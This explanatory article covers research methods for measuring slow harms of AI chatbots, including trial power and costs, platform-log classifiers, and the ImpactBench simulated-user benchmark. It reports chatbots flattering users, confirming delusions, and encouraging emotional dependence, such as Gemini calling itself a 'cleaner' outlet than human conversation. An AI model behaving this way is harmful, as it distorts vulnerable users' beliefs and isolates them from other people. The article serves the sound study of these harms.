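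### How much power the AI trials had

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample of 625 to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, but giving up AI reduced loneliness by only 0.10. They could still detect this because they surveyed people several times and compared each person with their own starting level. Their standard error was about 0.045, half of what it would have been with a single final survey of the 500 people who finished.

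Even so, if the true effect is 0.10, an identical experiment would have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting it. Reaching 80 percent would take about 1,000 people. When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the effect. If the true effect were 0.05, only about one in five such experiments would reach significance, and the ones that did would report an average effect of about 0.11. The estimate of 0.10 could therefore easily be too high.

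Kirk and colleagues had more people, but their number needed to harm of 23 comes from a small difference in risk, 25 percent against 21 percent. A trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to detect that difference with 80 percent power, and they had about 800 with warm models and 800 with cold ones. They checked only for an increase in risk, using a one-sided test, which requires somewhat fewer people. Their result was significant (p = 0.025), but a repeat of the same size could well miss the effect.

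### Harms that strike one person in a thousand

Some of the most serious suspected harms, such as a psychotic episode, may affect very few users. If a harm strikes 1 in 1,000 people during a study, the chance that a trial of 2,000 sees no case at all is

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14$$

Suppose a chatbot harms 1 in 1,000 users. If a trial has 2,000 participants and only half of them get the chatbot, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no case among those who do. Even if all 2,000 used it and none were harmed, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 670, with 95 percent confidence. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be possible, and among 100 million users it would mean 100,000 people harmed.

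To show that a chatbot causes such a harm, researchers need to compare rates. If the risk is $p_1$ without the chatbot and $p_2$ with it, the number of people needed in each group for 80 percent power is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 people, a trial would need roughly 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in total. We would expect about 24 cases without the chatbot and 47 with it. In a trial of 2,000 people, we would expect one case without the chatbot and two with it, a difference we couldn't distinguish from chance.

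These figures assume that the harm affects 1 in 1,000 people within the study period. If that is instead the yearly rate, only a thirteenth of the cases would occur during a four-week trial, which would need about 300,000 people per group. Sending more signals would barely help, because questioning the same 2,000 people more often doesn't increase the number who become psychotic.

### Recruiting people at higher risk

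Researchers can study fewer people by enriching the sample, which means recruiting people who are more likely to be harmed. If the risk in such a group is 1 in 50 and the chatbot doubles it, about 1,140 people per group are enough. But if only one chatbot user in 20 is at high risk, researchers would have to screen about 46,000 people, even if nobody refused. The result also might not apply to other users, because a chatbot that doubles the risk for people with a history of psychosis may have no effect on people without one.

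The main obstacle is ethical. Researchers would be giving vulnerable people something the researchers suspect is dangerous, and if they are right, the trial would harm about 23 of those people. Someone who is losing touch with reality may also be unable to give meaningful consent. A responsible team would step in at the first signs of trouble, which would prevent some of the outcomes the trial was meant to count.

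A trial that might reduce the danger is easier to justify. For example, researchers could recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot for hours every night and randomly give half of them a version that encourages breaks and contact with friends. They would still need clinicians on call and rules for stopping the trial early, since a sudden change in a chatbot that someone relies on can cause distress.

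### Starting from people who were harmed

In a case-control study, researchers find people who have already suffered the harm, such as patients admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode, and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who did not. If 20 percent of the comparison group had used chatbots heavily and heavy use doubles the odds of an episode, a study with about 170 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the link. Researchers would need about 340 people instead of 47,000, and they wouldn't have to expose anyone to a suspected danger.

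Case-control studies give much weaker evidence about causes. People in the early stages of psychosis may chat more because they can't sleep or have withdrawn from friends. Patients and their families, looking for an explanation, may also remember chatbot use that other people would forget. Dated usage logs reduce the reliance on memory and can show whether heavy use began before the first symptoms, but not whether it caused them. A case-control study also can't show how common the harm is unless researchers know how many users the cases came from.

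Seriously ill people may not be well enough to consent to having their chats read, and the chats of people who are ill or have died may contain other people's secrets. Reading these chats can also distress staff. At the inquest into the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, the psychiatrist who had reviewed the disturbing material she saw online reported losing sleep for weeks (Orben and Matias, 2025, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*).

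### What participants cost

On top of the bonuses of $80 and $5.71 for staying off AI, Zhao and colleagues paid each person $22.25 for completing all the surveys. If everyone had earned the full amount, the total would have been

$$625 \times 22.25 + 306 \times 80 + 319 \times 5.71 \approx \$40{,}000$$

The real figure was probably closer to $30,000, because some people dropped out or used AI. Neither figure includes the cost of screening 7,900 people or the recruitment website's fees.

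A four-week trial like that of Kirk and colleagues might take each person about six hours, with four spent on 20 conversations and their ratings, and two on the initial, weekly and final surveys. At that trial's rate of £12 an hour, each person would be paid £72, so 2,000 people would cost £144,000 before bonuses. The total would be £96,000 if each person took four hours, and £192,000 if each took eight.

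| Design | People | Pay per person | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation experiment, as run | 625 | $64 on average | At most $40,000 |
| Same experiment, with 80% power for an effect of 0.10 | 1,000 | $64 on average | $64,000 |
| Four-week chatbot trial | 2,000 | £72 | £144,000 |
| Same trial, high-risk users, harm rising from 1 to 2 in 50 | 2,280 | £72 | £164,000 |
| Same trial, general users, harm rising from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 47,000 | £72 | £3.4 million |
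| Case-control study with a one-hour interview | 340 | £12 | £4,000 |

A large AI company could easily afford the £3.4 million, but that is far more than most university researchers can spend on one study. Recruiting 47,000 people willing to chat every weekday for a month might be harder than paying them.

### What payments leave out

Staff often cost more than participants. If four people work on the four-week trial for a year, at a full cost of £80,000 each, that adds £320,000. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the number of participants. Doubling the sample from 2,000 to 4,000 would double participant pay but raise the total by only about 31 percent, which is another reason to recruit a large sample once a team has built what it needs.

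These studies can require substantial engineering. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 candidate steering vectors on eight high-end graphics processors, chose one with automated tests, and tried it at different strengths on 297 people. They then ran their own version of a large model for more than 37,000 conversations. Zhao and colleagues had to build their browser extension. Ibrahim and colleagues had less to build because they changed the behaviour of a model hosted by OpenAI with written instructions.

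Ethics review and welfare monitoring take time too. Kirk and colleagues' trial went through two reviews, one at the UK AI Security Institute and one at the Oxford Internet Institute. Participants received educational material every week and, at the end, an explanation of the research and advice on relationships with AI. They also had a button for reporting harm, but used it only to report technical problems. In a trial of 47,000 people, or one with high-risk users, some reports would probably be emergencies, and the team would need trained people to answer them at night and at weekends.

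### Studies that finish after the model is out of date

The delay may matter more than the three largest costs, because companies have usually replaced a model by the time researchers publish results on it.

| Study | Model | Data collection | Results posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, released July 2024 | April to June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o, version of November 2024 | January to April 2026 | May 2026 |
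| Zhao and colleagues | Whichever AI services participants normally used | May to July 2026 | November 2026 |

The first two studies appeared about a year and a half after the models they tested. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 three months later, and Cao was already using GPT-6 Astra to check the mathematics in a November 2026 paper. Kirk and colleagues took about eight months from the first participant to the published result. At one release every three months, that is long enough for two or three releases, and a year-long trial with five months of analysis would be long enough for five or six.

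Orben and Matias argue that this mismatch affects policy. According to a University of Cambridge article, they believe that research is now at times unusable because it lags so far behind technology, and that companies use the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation.

Researchers often have good reasons to choose an older model. Kirk and colleagues needed one whose internal activations they could change, which ruled out the leading commercial models. A fixed version also keeps the treatment constant, whereas a company might make its chatbot warmer or colder halfway through a trial.

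### When an old result still applies

A finding about one model is more likely to apply to a new one if it concerns a trait that researchers can measure in both. Kirk and colleagues' scale measures one such trait, relationship-seeking. In their study, attachment peaked at a steering strength of 0.5. If a new model scores about as high on the scale as the old one did at that strength, there is some reason to expect strong attachment to the new model.

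Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale across the models they tested. One unit of steering corresponded to about 2.4 points, so the rise was roughly 0.4 units a year. The median model of 2025 was at 0.28, so if the trend had continued, the median model of 2026 would be near 0.7, past the peak. This is a rough projection, and companies may have changed course since.

New abilities make it less certain that results from older chatbots apply to newer ones. The chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot that remembers a user's family, job and past quarrels might make people feel more understood even without flattering them. Zhao and colleagues' result depends less on any particular model, since it concerns people getting help from AI instead of from each other. If newer models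 can help with more tasks, they may replace more contact between people, but they might also save people time to spend with friends.

Findings of no harm are the least safe to apply to newer chatbots. Even if an older chatbot did not change people's beliefs in eight weeks, a more persuasive one might. Evidence of harm can also go out of date, for example if a company makes its model less sycophantic, but researchers can then check whether the behaviour that caused the harm is gone.

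A short bridging study can test whether an old result still applies to a new model. Researchers would randomly assign 400 people to the old or the new model for a week and compare outcomes that settle early, such as whether people see the AI as a friend or a tool. Paying each participant £12 an hour for an hour and a half would cost £7,200 in total, and the study could detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. If the two models had similar effects in the first week, the old month-long results would be a reasonable guide to the new model. If the effects differed, researchers would need a new long trial. The study is possible only while the old model is still available, which is easier to ensure if researchers can run the model themselves than if a company can withdraw it.

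## Cheaper substitutes: platform logs, simulated users and benchmarks

Long trials are slow and expensive, so researchers also use evidence they can get faster. They analyse conversations that companies have already stored, or have one language model play a user chatting with another model. Both methods record only what the user and chatbot write. Researchers have to infer from this whether someone is becoming dependent or isolated, and they can trust the inference only if they have checked it against what happens to real people.

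### Classifying millions of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before late 2024, according to The New York Times. Its later work with the MIT Media Lab included the four-week trial with 981 people and a study of ordinary use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of ordinary use, in which researchers ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. In each classification, a language model answered one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name.

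Five broad classifiers first check the conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. Twenty narrower ones look for specific behaviour, such as a user's distress when the chatbot is unavailable. A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has found something, which saves computation but loses any case the broad classifiers miss. The system stored only the classifiers' answers, and no person read the conversations.

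The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and tracked members of this group for up to three months. Among roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. A few triggered them in more than half, which an average across all users would hide.

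To measure change, the researchers fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most people's lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. But people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some of the falling lines may only reflect regression to the mean. The researchers also could not tell whether a rising line was due to the chatbot or to events in the person's life.

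OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) checked its classifiers against what people reported. Of the 4,076 users who answered a short survey, about 400 also had enough English conversations to analyse. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often expressed affection or sought support in their chats. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect how people relate to ChatGPT, but the survey was given only once and did not establish whether anyone had become lonelier. The study also excluded users who reported being under 18.

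### What happens after the chat closes

If a man talks to a chatbot about his divorce every night for a month and then stops, the platform's log would not show whether he had recovered, switched to a different chatbot or gone into hospital.

A language model could estimate the man's loneliness from his messages, in place of a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak, context-specific approximations. The tone of someone's messages to a chatbot may not reflect how lonely they are. For example, someone who complains to it every evening may have plenty of friends.

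Logs can also mislead a company about its own features. Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, but from the logs alone OpenAI might have concluded that voice was causing the attachment.

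### Rates of distress and reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is concerned about exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

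OpenAI cautions that such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are really attached in this way. A detector that finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else will flag about 800 people correctly and 700 by mistake. The company would report a rate of 0.15 percent, and nearly half of the people flagged would be false alarms.

A more basic limitation for slow harms is that a weekly rate doesn't show whether the same people are affected each week. If the same people are attached every week, 0.15 percent of users are affected over a year, and a small group may be in lasting trouble. If different people are attached each week, the yearly figure is 52 × 0.15 = 7.8 percent, but each person is affected for only one week. OpenAI could distinguish the two by checking how many of the people flagged in January were flagged again in April, but the post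 reports no such follow-up.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls users disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they found severe "reality distortion potential", where Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe reliance, where a user can't get through the day without the AI, appeared in about 0.04 percent, according to The Decoder.

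More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since random guesses would be that close at least half the time.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it drafted, and showed signs of harm such as regret. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them, so relying on complaints would miss these users.

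The potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. This doesn't show that individuals were becoming less independent, because different people may have been sending feedback by the end of the period, or the same sort of people may have started trusting Claude with more personal matters.

Two other Anthropic reports have a similar limitation. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found emotional or personal motives in 2.9 percent of conversations, and that people usually sounded slightly more positive by the end of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that it can conclude little about dependence without following users over time. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people asked what to do in their lives,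 and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The researchers filtered the sample for unique users, which stops heavy users from dominating the results but also removes any record of people returning.

| Report | What it counts | Rate | Results for the same users over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Emotional signs in heavy voice users' chats | Under 1% of chats for most users, over half for a few | Yes, up to three months |
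| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | No |
| | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | No |
| | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | No |
| | Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% of conversations | No |
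| Anthropic, June 2025 | Emotional or personal motives | 2.9% of conversations | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Sycophancy when people seek guidance | 9% of those conversations | No |

The percentages aren't comparable between companies, because some measure the share of users affected each week and others measure the share of conversations. A person who has 50 conversations in a week and becomes distressed in one of them counts as an affected user in the first measure, but only one of their 50 conversations counts as affected in the second.

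### Routes for outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other control over what the teams published.

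Nobody could read the conversations, so it was hard to notice when a badly worded question had put some of them in the wrong category. The teams first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. In the early results from Oxford, Claude was warmer in conversations where people were more positive, but either could have caused the other, and a snapshot does little to show which did. Each study drew its own sample from a fixed window in April and May, so the samples are of little use for studying changes over many months.

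Donated chat histories are better suited to studying slow change, because an export can cover years of one person's conversations. But they come from too few people to study rare patterns of use. If 0.15 percent of users are heavily attached to a chatbot, even 1,000 donors would include only one or two such users.

Donated chats would be particularly useful for checking the companies' classifiers. OpenAI has published the instructions for its classifiers, so researchers could run them on donated conversations and compare the results with what donors report about their loneliness and friendships.

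### Experiments during a product release

A company could measure a new feature's effects cheaply by releasing it in stages. For example, it could give a memory feature to a random half of users now and to the rest in three months. Just before the second release, it would ask a random sample from each half how lonely they have felt and how often they have seen friends. Because the halves were chosen at random, a difference between them would be evidence of the feature's effect.

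Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with 80 percent power would take about 6,300 answers from each half. If 5 percent of people respond to the survey, the company would have to invite about 250,000, which is easy for a service with hundreds of millions of users. An academic trial of that size would cost far more.

The survey answers could still be biased, because people who like the new feature may be more willing to respond and people who have left the service won't see a survey inside the app. The company could email former users and use its logs to check whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't. The comparison would also measure the effect of being offered the feature, which would understate the effect on those who use it if many people leave it off. To study harms that take a year to appear, the company would have to keep a small group without the feature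 for that long.

Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Experimenting without consent is easier to defend when the company would have released the feature anyway, because a launch without measurement exposes everyone to the same risk and teaches nobody anything. That argument doesn't justify making a chatbot more manipulative for some users to see what happens. A company could avoid most of the problem by inviting users to join a research panel and randomising only those who agree. If 1 percent of 100 million users joined, the panel would have a million members, though they might be less vulnerable than the people who declined.

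Privacy is a concern even if nobody reads the chats, because a label such as "probably dependent" is sensitive once attached to an account. Phang and colleagues stored only the classifiers' results, but linked them to internal user identifiers so they could follow people over time. A research team could keep the labels apart from the systems that choose what to show or sell to users, and delete them when the study ends.

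The conflict of interest is harder to remove. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company may therefore learn that the version its users like best also harms them most. Registering the outcomes in advance and giving outside researchers the right to publish would make such a result harder to hide. The company would still decide which features to test, so outsiders should have some say in that too.

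### How ImpactBench simulates a user

Researchers can test a model before anyone uses it by having another model play the user. A recent example is Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers turn a concern into a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the chatbot presents itself as understanding the user better than other people do.
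2. A language model writes three scenarios for each criterion, with a teenage and an adult version of each. A scenario describes the user, their goal and certain moves to make at set points, such as asking for a comparison with a relative.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It adapts to the chatbot's replies but still makes the planned moves.
4. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred.
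5. Software converts the judgement into a pass or a fail, depending on whether the behaviour is desirable.

Testing ten chatbots on 809 criteria, with six scenarios for each criterion, produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 percent. They avoided harmful behaviours in 35 percent of the tests for behaviours linked to emotional dependence and in 72 percent of the tests based on psychotic messages.

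Some failures appeared only after several turns, so a test of the first reply alone would have missed them. For example, a simulated user complained to Gemini 3.7 Flash that their sister had responded to their stress with unwanted advice. Gemini at first said its replies were different from human understanding, but when the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

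These percentages don't show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. Reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of the conversations they checked. Anthropic found that real users pushed back in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, and less often on other topics. Pressure matters, since Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of guidance conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without it.

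Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts check several parts of the procedure. A majority of the outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed. They were less sure that the conversations tested the right thing, and considered the examples adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments. The judge was also one of the ten chatbots tested, and it and its sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, ranked highest. That may be deserved, but a judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

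All these checks concern how well the judge and the scenarios worked. None compared a chatbot's score with what happened to its users, and the researchers state that passing a test doesn't show that people become less dependent. For example, a chatbot that never uses pet names might still take up a user's every evening.

### Why simulated people can't replace a month of real ones

Researchers could extend such a simulation from six turns to six months by having a language model play a lonely student who chats every night, and asking the "student" each Friday how lonely they felt. The answers would be the model's predictions of how such a student would feel. If its training data contain many stories about people falling in love with chatbots, the simulated student may become attached because the model is reproducing the usual plot of those stories.

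Simulated users also tend to drift out of character. Even within six turns, repeated runs of the same ImpactBench scenario differed 18.9 percent of the time in whether the conversation covered its objectives. Planning certain moves in advance reduced this to 6.1 percent. Small departures would add up over months. If simulated users each had a 98 percent chance of staying in character in each conversation and never recovered after a lapse, only 57 percent would still be in character after 28 daily chats. A researcher might then mistake a change in the simulation for an effect of the chatbot.

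Scripting more of the simulated user's actions would keep it in character, but would also determine the outcome. If researchers instruct a simulated student to cancel plans with friends in week three, the cancellation is not evidence that the chatbot caused it.

A better test would repeat a trial whose results are already known. Researchers could have simulated users talk to the warm and cold models from Kirk and colleagues' experiment and see whether the gap in engagement shrinks over twenty sessions, as it did with people. The language model simulating the users would have to predate the published results, or it might reproduce them. If the gap did shrink, that would justify some trust in simulations of engagement, but not of loneliness or lost friendships.

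Simulations over many sessions are still useful for testing the chatbot. Researchers could give a chatbot with memory ten weekly conversations in which a simulated user mentions low mood, and check whether its replies address the pattern. The simulated user doesn't need realistic feelings, because the researchers are measuring only the chatbot's replies.

### A staged programme

Each method can help researchers decide where to use the more expensive ones.

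| Stage | How often | What it can establish | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn benchmarks | Every release | Whether the model's replies have changed | More flattery, or more attempts to keep users talking |
| Logs of a fixed group of consenting users | Continuously | Whether use or signs of reliance persist and grow | A growing group of users with rising reliance |
| Experience sampling with a few hundred people | Once or twice a year | What the signs in the logs mean for people's lives | A link with loneliness or less human contact |
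| Large randomised trials | For selected design questions | Whether a feature causes the harm | – |

The small sampling studies matter more than their size suggests, because they calibrate the logs. Suppose a classifier flags 2 percent of users as dependent. Researchers survey 300 flagged and 300 unflagged users repeatedly for a month, and find that 40 percent of the flagged and 3 percent of the unflagged really are dependent. The share of dependent users on the whole platform is then

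$$0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.037$$

or 3.7 percent. The classifier's figure of 2 percent was too low, more than half of the people it flagged weren't dependent, and it missed almost four out of five who were. With only 300 unflagged people, the 3 percent has a margin of error of about two points either way, so it would be worth surveying more of them. The researchers would also have to repeat the exercise now and then, since people may express dependence differently as chatbots change.

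A programme that acted only when the cheaper stages flagged a problem would miss harms that don't show up in the text of conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and travel tips instead of calling their mother won't trigger a classifier for emotional reliance. Some of the sampling studies should therefore recruit ordinary users at random, even when the benchmarks and logs show no problem.

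Researchers should reserve the large trials for questions whose answers would change a product, such as whether a companion app should remember everything its users tell it. Companies release models too quickly for researchers to test every one this way.

### What companies have committed to

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. On difficult test conversations about reliance, its automated graders rated 97 percent of the updated model's replies acceptable, up from 50 percent. This commitment covers the first stage of such a programme, which is testing the model's replies. OpenAI could meet it without finding out whether users become less reliant.

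OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that connects one person's separate conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them if they make a later request look dangerous. In the company's tests, this improved safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. A similar system could help a chatbot notice growing dependence, but keeping notes on users' emotional attachments for months would be much more intrusive.

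Anthropic used its findings on sycophancy to write training scenarios for newer models. In stress tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The company also sees promise in interviewing people some time after Claude has given them guidance. Such interviews would begin to fill the gap in its logs, particularly if it interviewed the same people more than once.

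Medicines regulators can require a manufacturer to keep studying a drug after it is approved. A similar duty for chatbots would need careful wording, because companies that only had to publish the share of users with signs of dependence could lower that figure by making their classifiers less sensitive. OpenAI already warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A useful rule would have outsiders check the classifiers against surveys of real users and require companies to report how many flagged users still show the same signs three months later.
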